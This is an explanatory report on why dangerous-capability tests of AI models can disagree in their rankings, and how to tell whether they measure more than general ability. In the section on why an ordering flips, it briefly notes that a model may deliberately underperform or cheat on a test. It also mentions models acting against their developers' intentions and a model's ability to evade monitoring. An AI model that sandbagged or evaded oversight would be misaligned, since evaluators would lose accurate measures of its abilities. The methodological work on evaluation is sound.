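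Scores on dangerous-capability tests follow general ability at least as closely as scores on ordinary benchmarks do. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks into one number per model, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71 percent. They compared this number with each model's results on the safety benchmarks, including WMDP, the set of questions on hazardous knowledge. The correlations with WMDP scores were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. They report these as negative because they counted knowing less as safer. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.82 between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

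Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) reached a similar result without deciding in advance which benchmarks measured general ability. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, analyzed the answers of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, using a form of item response theory that lets each question depend on several abilities. The analysis found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. Models with stronger general reasoning knew more of the hazardous material in WMDP, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation between WMDP and safety had a magnitude of only 0.21 and was not significant at the 1 percent level. Ai2 counted a refusal on WMDP as a good result, so if refusals had driven the scores, the correlation with safety would probably have been stronger.

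A correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variation in WMDP scores unexplained by general reasoning. Some of that is noise, and some may be knowledge specific to weapons. *BenchMIRT* was unlikely to find a separate ability of that kind, because only one of its 16 benchmarks tested hazardous knowledge. The models it covers also date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Taking general ability out of the comparison

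Partial correlation measures how far two tests agree once general ability is taken into account. The evaluator predicts each model's score on tests A and B from its general ability, *G*, and notes how far the model beats or misses each prediction. The partial correlation is the correlation between these two sets of differences:

*r*(AB, given *G*) = (*r*(AB) − *r*(A*G*) × *r*(B*G*)) / √((1 − *r*(A*G*)²)(1 − *r*(B*G*)²))

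Suppose that two danger tests correlate at 0.90 with each other, and that each correlates at 0.95 with general ability.

1. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, between the tests.
2. The observed correlation is 0.90, so the numerator is −0.0025.
3. The denominator is 1 − 0.9025, or 0.0975.
4. The partial correlation is −0.0025/0.0975, or about −0.03.

The high agreement between A and B adds no information beyond general ability. If a model does better on A than its general ability predicts, we have no reason to expect the same on B. In the next table, the correlation between the two tests stays at 0.90, and only their link with general ability changes.

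| Correlation of each test with general ability | Correlation expected from general ability alone | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The partial correlation is sensitive to small errors. If the two tests in the first row correlated at 0.92 instead of 0.90, it would be 0.18 instead of −0.03. With 20 models, the 95 percent interval around −0.03 runs from about −0.47 to 0.43.

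A noisy measure of general ability is a more serious problem, because controlling for it removes only part of general ability's effect. Suppose the first row is the truth, but the evaluator's index of general ability has a reliability of 0.9. Each test will then correlate with the index at about 0.90, and the partial correlation will be 0.47. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the tests share something specific to the danger. Using an index that averages many benchmarks, excluding the danger tests themselves, helps. Even then, a positive result may come from something else the two tests share, such as a multiple-choice format.

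NIST published scores for seven models on two cyber tests, CVE-Bench and CyBench, and on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and software engineering. Scores on the two cyber tests correlate at 0.80. The table shows how that correlation changes after controlling for general ability, measured in two ways.

| What the calculation controls for | Correlation with CVE-Bench | Correlation with CyBench | Partial correlation between the cyber tests |
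|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five knowledge and mathematics benchmarks | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Both results suggest that the cyber tests share something beyond general ability, but seven models are too few to establish it. The interval around 0.66 runs from −0.32 to 0.96. Controlling for software engineering lowers the figure, but programming is part of hacking, so doing so may remove some of the ability that the cyber tests are meant to measure.

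### When general ability is part of the danger

The same objection applies to general ability as a whole. To break into a network, a model has to read unfamiliar code, plan several steps ahead and recover from mistakes, and these skills also help on ordinary benchmarks. If these skills are what makes a model dangerous, two good danger tests will follow general ability closely, and the partial correlation between them may be near zero. Ren and colleagues interpret their WMDP results this way, concluding that more capable models are more likely to have knowledge that people could misuse. They don't treat the correlation with general ability as a fault in the test.

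The high correlation fits both interpretations, so it doesn't show which is right. If a company trains a new model in much the same way as its reference model, dangerous capability and general ability will probably rise together, and the dangerous-capability tests will usually rank the two models correctly. But cheaper general benchmarks usually would too.

Dangerous-capability tests are most useful for models whose dangerous capabilities are out of line with their general ability. For example, a developer might train a model heavily on virology without making it better at anything else. An index of general ability would miss the change. If two dangerous-capability tests rank ordinary models similarly, that is little evidence that either test would detect it, because ordinary models rarely have such uneven abilities.

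Kimi K3 may be a partial exception. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the model scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, while government testers found it far behind the leading models at hacking. But it also lagged far behind in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may have overstated its general ability. If so, a better general index would have predicted the weak hacking score.

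### Testing for added predictive value

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with translated benchmarks. They compared machine translations of MMLU in five Nordic and Baltic languages with tests that people had written in those languages. Across 29 models, tau-b between the translated and local tests ranged from 0.51 to 0.89. They warn that even a high tau cannot show that one test can replace another, because strong models tend to do well on both.

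They therefore tested whether the translated score helps predict the local one beyond what is already known about a model. For each pair of tests, they fitted two regressions. The first predicts a model's local score from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language, and the second also includes its translated MMLU score. If the second predicts significantly better, the translated test adds predictive value.

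An effect counted as robust if it was statistically significant, if its bootstrap interval excluded zero, and if it stayed positive and significant with each of 17 model families left out in turn. Four of the seven pairs met this standard, two were marginal, and one showed no significant effect. Four of the pairs appear below.

| Local test | Tau-b with translated MMLU | Extra variation explained, in percentage points | Evidence of added value |
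|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 | Not significant |

The first two rows have almost the same tau, but the translated test added about five times as much explained variation in the first row as in the second. Model size and reading ability already explained 95.4 percent of the variation in the Estonian scores, though, so the translated test's small addition was about half of what remained.

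This study's controls are fairly crude, since a model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. When Thellmann and colleagues added each model's English MMLU score as a third control, six of the seven pairs still showed a significant effect. They caution that added predictive value does not prove two tests measure the same thing. The test of Swedish facts was the only one without multiple-choice answers, so its format may partly explain the weak result.

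An evaluator could use the same method to decide whether cyber questions can replace practical hacking tasks. The first regression would predict the practical score from an index of general ability, and the second would add the question score as a predictor. The method needs many more models than most dangerous-capability evaluations include, and it works only if some of those models are better or worse at hacking than their general ability suggests.

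### Models whose dangerous knowledge was changed

The most informative comparisons are between two models that differ in dangerous knowledge but hardly differ in general ability. A test that measures only general ability would rank them more or less by chance.

*Deep Ignorance* trained models of this kind from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from unfiltered data. For the others, it used a list of keywords to remove documents about hazardous biology. The strict filter dropped every document with at least two keywords, about 8 percent of the main training data. The looser filter passed those documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones.

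They then gave every model two tests based on WMDP's biology questions. The first was multiple choice and left out the questions that models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the options never appeared together, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each one. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either test.

| Filter in main training, then in final training | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general benchmarks |
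|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict, strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, looser | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Looser, looser | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Looser, strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The unfiltered model scored higher than all four filtered models on both dangerous-capability tests, by at least six points on the first and nearly ten on the second. General ability can't explain this, because three of the filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one on the general benchmarks.

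Yet tau between the two danger tests is zero, because they put five pairs of models in the same order and five in opposite orders. All five reversals are between filtered models, whose scores are too close to separate. An evaluator who reported only tau would miss the agreement on the four comparisons that matter.

These results have two weaknesses as a check on WMDP. Both tests use largely the same questions, so their results would partly agree anyway. The keyword list also came from a collection of papers that includes sources for WMDP's questions, so the filter may have lowered WMDP scores more than it lowered dangerous knowledge in general. A biology test written by other people from other sources would provide stronger evidence.

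The order also depends on what information the models can use. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well too. A company that ranks its filtered model below an unfiltered one on closed-book questions therefore can't assume the gap will remain once both can search the web.

The ranking can also depend on elicitation. The researchers treated some models with circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal representation of dangerous material. Before any tampering, these models scored about as low as the filtered ones. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. A danger test that includes this kind of retraining should therefore rank the circuit-broken models above the filtered ones, even if the two tie without it.

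Adding dangerous knowledge to a model produces the opposite kind of pair. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes one such pair, built from Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Other researchers trained it further on 110 such viruses. The new version gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, so a sound test of that skill should rank it above the original.

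Two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro allow the same comparison among much stronger models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking during training and traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material and tasks included. Each had three attempts per task to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model 81.0 percent.

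The order is as expected, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tasks. The smallest test that could produce both percentages has 21 tasks, with one version solving 19 and the other 17. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck. With 200 tasks, the gap would be about 2.7 times its standard error, even without allowing for the overlap in tasks. We would also need general scores for both versions to rule out that the removal made the model a little weaker at everything.

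*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33 percent. The released K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher even without the security material, and removing that material lowered its score by fewer than ten points. This suggests that most of the improvement came from better general coding and reasoning, which supports the view that general ability is a large part of the danger in hacking. Biology may be different, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* fell close to chance on one test but kept their general ability.

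Moonshot both removed the data and designed the test, so an independent check would be valuable. It could compare K3.1 Pro with models that score lower on general ability. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If several independent cyber tests put GPT-6 Astra clearly ahead, they would be measuring something that the index doesn't.

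A test can rank a single pair correctly by luck. If it measured only general ability, it would rank all five of five independent pairs correctly about once in 32 attempts, provided each pair was evenly matched in that ability, so five is a reasonable minimum. The four comparisons in *Deep Ignorance* provide less evidence than four independent pairs would because they share one unfiltered model. A company could create more pairs by training copies of its own models on dangerous material, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and checking that their general scores stay about the same. It would need to keep those copies secure.

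## Finding out why an ordering flipped

When two models swap places between versions of a test, an evaluator needs to know why before deciding which order to trust. The main causes are noise, grading faults, test settings, unequal preparation, and tests that measure different things. It makes sense to check for them in that order because the earlier checks generally take less work. Evaluators can look for noise and grading faults in results they already have. Checking the settings takes new runs, and checking preparation can take new training.

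No single experiment can prove that two tests measure different things, so evaluators should consider this explanation last. An evaluator who starts with it may credit a model with a special skill when a bug in the grading software caused the flip.

| Cause | Sign that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | One of the leads is within its margin of error | Run more tasks, or report the pair as unresolved |
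| Grading fault | The order changes when someone regrades the same answers | Correct the grading and rescore both versions |
| Test settings | The order changes with one setting while the items stay the same | Choose settings that fit the decision, and report how often other settings reverse the order |
| Unequal preparation | The order changes once both models have had the same practice | Give both models the same training, if the decision is about what they could become |
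| Different things measured | The flip survives the other checks and follows particular kinds of task | Report the results separately, and use the measure that fits the decision |

A flip can have more than one of these causes. A model may also deliberately underperform or cheat on a test, which can change its rank without any change in its ability.

### Noise

If either model's lead is within its margin of error, chance alone could explain the flip, as it could for the invented models B and C. An evaluator who can't run more tasks should report the pair as unresolved and not look for other causes.

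Large panels contain too many pairs of models to examine one by one. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) addressed this problem for a panel of 61 models that it ranked twice, once by their scores on Natural Questions Open and once by their scores on ARC Challenge. Both benchmarks test question answering. It rearranged the two rankings to match as closely as the confidence intervals allowed, which left only the statistically significant differences in order. The rankings still disagreed substantially, so noise was not the main explanation.

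This method treats two rankings as agreeing unless the intervals rule it out. It therefore provides good evidence that a remaining flip is real, but weak evidence that two rankings agree, because a test with very few items has intervals wide enough to fit almost any order.

### Grading faults

A grading fault changes the scores but not the models' answers, so an evaluator can find it by regrading the stored answers, which costs much less than running the models again.

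An evaluator could try this on BioLP-Bench, a model-graded test of laboratory protocols on which DeepSeek-R1 scored far below o4-mini despite beating it on ProtocolQA. A biologist could regrade a sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the gap shrank, the grader would be part of the explanation, and if it stayed the same, the evaluator could look for other causes.

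Software packages can also grade the same benchmark in different ways. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. The model's scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. On TruthfulQA, one package compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D.

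Each package also drew its own 300 questions, but that alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points. Neither package was broken. The mistake would be to measure a new model with one package and compare the result with a rival's score from a report that used another. Rescoring both models with the same package would correct the comparison.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Reflection reports that Beam, its open-weight model, refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. If a grader counts refusals as wrong answers, a cautious model can rank below a less capable one that answers everything. Counting refusals separately shows whether this has happened. If the lower-scoring model refused far more questions, the evaluator should compare the two on questions that both attempted.

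### Test settings

*SafetyRepro* also contains a larger experiment on how far settings alone can change an order. Li and colleagues tested three open models of similar size (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi) on five benchmarks related to alignment. They varied four settings:

- the prompt, with four templates
- the randomness of the model's output, with three levels
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five)
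- the scoring method, which either read a label from the model's written answer or compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers

Scoring by probabilities doesn't work with random output, so four of the benchmarks had 48 usable combinations of settings. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, can be scored only by probabilities and had 12. Counting each combination separately for every model and benchmark gives 612 cells.

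For each pair of models, they calculated what we can call the minority-verdict rate. Let *N*₊ be the number of combinations in which model A scores higher, *N*₋ the number in which model B does, and |*C*| the total number of combinations, including ties. Then:

Minority-verdict rate = min(*N*₊, *N*₋)/|*C*|

If A leads in 30 of 48 combinations, B leads in 16 and they tie in two, the rate is 16/48, or 33 percent. A rate of zero means no combination puts the usual loser ahead. The highest possible rate is 50 percent, when each model leads in half the combinations. The table gives the highest rate for any pair of models on each benchmark, and how many of the six possible orders of the three models appeared at least once.

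| Benchmark | Subject | Combinations | Highest minority-verdict rate | Orders reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 48 | 48% | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 44% | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 48 | 35% | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 48 | 29% | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 25% | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, someone free to choose the settings could publish any of the six possible orders of the three models. One of those orders appeared only at the setting with the most random output. Ruling out that setting leaves five orders, which would still let a developer put any of the three models first.

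The results also show how to trace a flip to a particular setting. On TruthfulQA, all 12 combinations that used probabilities gave the same order. The highest minority-verdict rate was 36 percent among combinations that used written answers, and 48 percent when the two scoring methods were mixed. The scoring method was therefore part of the cause. On XSTest, the rate was higher for written answers alone (36 percent) than for the mixture (29 percent), so the flips there didn't depend on switching methods.

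Li and colleagues checked for grading faults too. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, their software could extract an answer from only 88 percent of ToxiGen outputs and 91 percent of XSTest outputs. XSTest still produced all six orders when they kept only the combinations in which the software could extract an answer from at least 95 percent of every model's outputs. They had also audited their code before the final run and fixed eight problems, the most important being a fault that cut prompts short.

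The study raises a concern about dangerous-capability tests but offers little direct evidence about them, because it covers three small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on consumer hardware, and none of its five benchmarks measures a dangerous capability. The reversal rate also counts every lead, however small. With about 295 items per benchmark, a one-item lead is a third of a percentage point, so some of the reversals may be between models that were nearly tied. Larger gaps between models would make reversals rarer, while the extra settings of an agent test, such as tools and time limits, could make them more common.

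An evaluator can still use the same rate on the one or two pairs that matter to a decision. If a new model scores below its reference in 47 of 48 reasonable combinations, the order is fairly secure. If it does so in only 28, the evaluator shouldn't rely on whichever combination was tried first. A company worried about skilled attackers may care more about the settings that bring out the most ability than about the majority of settings.

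### Guidance and token budgets in cyber tests

CyBench, the set of 40 hacking challenges, provided an early example in 2024. It tested models on each challenge in two ways. In unguided runs, the model had to find the flag on its own. In guided runs, it worked through a series of smaller questions, called subtasks, that led to the flag. These are the results for three of the models tested, all of which are long out of date.

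| Model | Flags found without guidance | Flags found with guidance | Subtasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

Each column has a different leader. The swap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could easily be noise, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven challenges to GPT-4o's five without guidance, and six to GPT-4o's seven with it. The difference in the subtask column is less likely to be noise. o1-preview answered far more subtasks than GPT-4o but found fewer flags, so it may have been better at single steps and worse at completing a whole attack. The unguided results are a better measure of what a model can do alone. Subtask scores are more useful for separating models that almost never find a flag, or for judging how much a model could help a person who knows the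 next step.

The token budget can also matter a great deal. It limits how much text an agent can read and write, and therefore how long it can keep working. Models gain different amounts from a larger budget, so their order can depend on which budget the evaluator chooses. In an invented example, model X gains five points with every tenfold increase in the budget and model Y gains 12.

| Budget | Model X (invented) | Model Y (invented) |
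|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 30% | 24% |
| 10 million tokens | 35% | 36% |
| 100 million tokens | 40% | 48% |

The lines cross at about seven million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at one million would report that X is the better hacker, and testing on more tasks at the same budget would only make that result look more certain.

The UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of token budgets in a 2026 study of simulated network attacks by seven models released over 18 months. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. At a fixed budget, each new generation of models did better than the one before. This suggests that larger budgets don't usually reverse the order of models from different generations, but it is weaker evidence about rival models released at about the same time.

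Unequal token budgets are a more obvious possible cause of a flip. With a 59 percent gain, a model that completes ten steps of an attack on the small budget would complete about 16 on the large one. That could put an older model with a large budget ahead of a newer one with a small budget. Evaluators should run both models at several budgets and report the whole curve. If one model costs much more per token, they should also compare them at equal cost, because money is more likely than tokens to limit an attacker.

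### Unequal preparation

A model can also lead on a test because its developer trained it on similar tasks, even if the training data didn't include the test itself. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by training every model on the same examples before testing it, a method they call train-before-test. They used 61 models from six families, all with fewer than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's examples, which produced 1,464 trained models, and then tested each one on other questions from the same benchmark.

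If two benchmarks had ranked models differently only because some models had practiced more than others, the training should have brought their rankings closer together. It did so for 95 percent of the 276 benchmark pairs. The table gives the average Kendall's tau.

| Rankings compared | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics benchmarks with each other | 0.56 | 0.82 |
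| Language-understanding benchmarks with each other | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, with all the others | 0.23 | 0.73 |

If we ignore ties, the first row means that the share of model pairs the benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 25 percent to 13 percent. Unequal preparation therefore seems to explain about half of the disagreement between these benchmarks. It probably explains more of the disagreement for MRPC, which had looked like a test of something unusual.

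One objection is that equal training ranks models by their potential rather than their current ability. Suppose model X beats model Y at hacking as released, but Y wins after both practise on the same challenges. If customers can only use the released models, X is more dangerous today. If both models are open-weight, an attacker can train Y further, so the order after training matters more. Equal training would also undo some deliberate safety measures. Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and practice on hacking tasks could restore some of the lost skill. That possibility is a reason to run the test on an open-weight model, but if users can't retrain the model, the test would make the safety measure look less useful than it is.

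Another difficulty is that the new agreement may come from general ability. After the training, a single number per model accounted for 85 percent of the variation in scores, up from 69 percent, and that number correlated with each model's pretraining compute. Benchmarks on different subjects agreed almost as closely as benchmarks on the same subject.

The method is also hard to apply directly. CyBench has only 40 challenges, far fewer than the 1,000 training examples that Zhang and colleagues required, and a large set of practice questions about weapons would be hazardous. They also used the same training settings for every model, which may suit some models better than others. A simpler check is to put the same few worked examples in both models' prompts. If the gap between the models narrows sharply, one of them may have been held back more by the unfamiliar format than by a lack of skill.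 If the gap doesn't change, the evaluator has learned little, because a few examples can't replace months of training on similar tasks.

### Different things measured: the dispute over pretraining loss

If a flip remains after all these checks, both orderings may be correct, each for a different question. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about such a case in November and December 2026.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and rewards for good results shape its behaviour. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

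Loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using this measure to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. To start the process, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI measured these losses on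 a fixed set of unseen material from its own codebase. They calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's capability index, a single score for each model's overall ability after all its training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

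| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 are tied on loss. Loss and the index rank three of the other five pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders. Both reversed pairs include GPT-4.5. Its loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, a gap worth more than a year of progress at OpenAI's earlier pace, but it scores 12 points lower on the index. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, as the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026) notes. Similarly, oaoage reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

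An independent test supports part of the index's order. METR had earlier estimated the length of task that GPT-4.5 could complete half the time, and found that it did better than GPT-4o and worse than o1. But METR also placed GPT-4.5 below the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet), which scores four points lower than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that o1 was more capable than GPT-4.5, but some small gaps on the index may not be real.

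### What each side gets right

Pachocki had anticipated the main objection. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki's proposal lists four difficulties: comparing laboratories, connecting loss to practical evaluations, accounting for advances outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go. The two companies therefore agree that loss is an incomplete measure, but they differ over how much to rely on a limit on it.

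Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress even though many benchmarks have become obsolete. Larsen and colleagues also consider loss harder to game than a promise to make a convincing safety case, because it is a concrete metric. They would prefer a broader proposal, but they support this one because they expect it to slow capabilities development and establish a baseline standard that can be amended later.

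Besides the missing stage of training, Kaplan objects that developers could change their training methods in ways that worsen the measured loss without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, which makes the loss infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices. Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Kaplan would therefore also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

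Comparing laboratories raises a more basic problem with settings. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers divide text into tokens differently, which affects a loss calculated per token. OpenAI changed its own method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. oaoage reports that only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable, because Anthropic measured its losses on its own code. Dividing by bytes of text instead of tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did, would solve part of this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

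Train-before-test may reconcile the two orders. When Zhang and colleagues ranked models as released, perplexity agreed poorly with benchmark scores, with an average tau of 0.47. But among models that had only been pretrained, perplexity before the extra training agreed much better with benchmark scores after it, with a tau of 0.77. Loss may therefore be a fair guide to what a model could do after equal further training, while the capability index measures what it can do after the training it actually received. On this reading, GPT-4.5 would outperform o3 if both were given equal further training, even though o3 is more capable as released. The evidence comes from small models and light training, so it may not hold for the far heavier reinforcement learning behind a model like o3.

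Token budgets may account for some of the remaining disagreement. OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its earlier trend, while two capability indices have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If that is right, measuring the indices at a different budget might change how closely they follow the loss. METR presented the idea in a research note that received less review than its usual reports.

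Which measure to use depends on the decision. A company about to release a finished model needs to know what that model can do, so the index is the better guide. A regulator deciding whether a developer may train an existing model further has more reason to look at loss.

### Weights in a combined ranking

A capability index can itself cause flips, because its ranking depends on how the benchmarks are combined. *BenchScope* analysed a six-benchmark leaderboard and found that random weights often changed which model came first. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on one of the six benchmarks, a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH.

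Equal weights are not neutral either. Scores on two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same thing twice. *BenchScope* estimated that the six benchmarks provided roughly as much variety as 1.7 independent ones. Adding a seventh benchmark similar to BBH would have made the leaderboard look broader while moving the ranking further towards models that are good at that kind of task.

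Sometimes no set of weights can represent both of two benchmarks well. If two benchmarks have a correlation of *r* and the evaluator averages them after putting them on the same scale, the average has this correlation with each one:

√((1 + *r*)/2)

Giving one benchmark more weight raises the average's correlation with that benchmark and lowers it with the other, so equal weights maximize the lower of the two correlations. Among a selected group of 188 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlated at −0.64. The formula then gives √0.18, or 0.42, for the average's correlation with each benchmark, so any combined ranking of those models would be a poor guide to at least one of the two skills.

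Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5, because larger models tended to do better on both. The formula then gives 0.87, so the same average looks like a good summary. An evaluator who tested the weights on a wide panel of models could miss the conflict among the few models relevant to a decision.

To find out whether weights caused a flip, the evaluator can first compare the models on each benchmark. If one model wins on all of them, the weights in an average can't be the cause. If each model wins on some, the evaluator can calculate the weights at which the order changes. Suppose model X leads by six points on a test of finding software flaws and model Y leads by four on a test of exploiting them. Y comes out ahead only if exploiting gets more than 60 percent of the weight. People who understand how attacks work can then debate whether exploiting should get that much weight,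 which is more useful than debating which model is better overall.

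## When the order is preserved and the decision is still wrong

An evaluator can trace every flip in the rankings to its cause and still clear a dangerous model, because some errors affect all the models alike. These errors change the scores but not the order, so comparing rankings will never reveal them.

### Elicitation that falls short for every model

Suppose an evaluator tests five models on hacking tasks and gives them only basic tools, although a determined attacker would build better tools. The company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 percent or more.

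| Model (invented) | Score in the test | Score with better tools | Verdict from the test | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 55% | 75% | Cleared | Extra safeguards |
| K | 50% | 70% | Cleared | Extra safeguards |
| L | 45% | 65% | Cleared | Extra safeguards |
| M | 30% | 50% | Cleared | Cleared |
| N | 20% | 40% | Cleared | Cleared |

Both sets of scores put the models in the same order, so tau is 1, but the test clears three models that need extra safeguards. The evaluator would make the same mistakes on new tasks if they kept the same tools. A safety margin of 15 points would catch all three models, but the evaluator can't tell from the models' order how wide the margin should be.

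Real tests have understated models' capabilities in this way. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, results kept improving with larger token budgets, so the scores at smaller budgets were only lower bounds on what the models could do.

ABC-Bench provides an example from biology. Liu and colleagues found that o4-mini did better at programming a real laboratory robot than at the same kind of task in simulation. In the laboratory, an assistant gave the model the exact error message whenever a script failed to compile, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one attempt. In the simulation, the model could have checked its scripts with the manufacturer's software but didn't always do so thoroughly. Liu and colleagues suspect this explains the difference. If they are right, a prompt telling models to keep checking until the script ran might have raised the simulated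 scores.

It is harder to find a clear case in which a developer judged a model to be below a threshold, retested it later with better tools and found it above. That may be because developers have little reason to retest old models.

An evaluator can look for this problem by increasing the effort in stages. If the scores stop rising, that is some evidence that they are close to the models' full ability with that type of tool. If the scores are still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator should report them as lower bounds.

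### Errors in the scale

The scale can be wrong even when the models have done their best. METR reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task that the model would complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert takes, and not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, writes the curve as

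*P*(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

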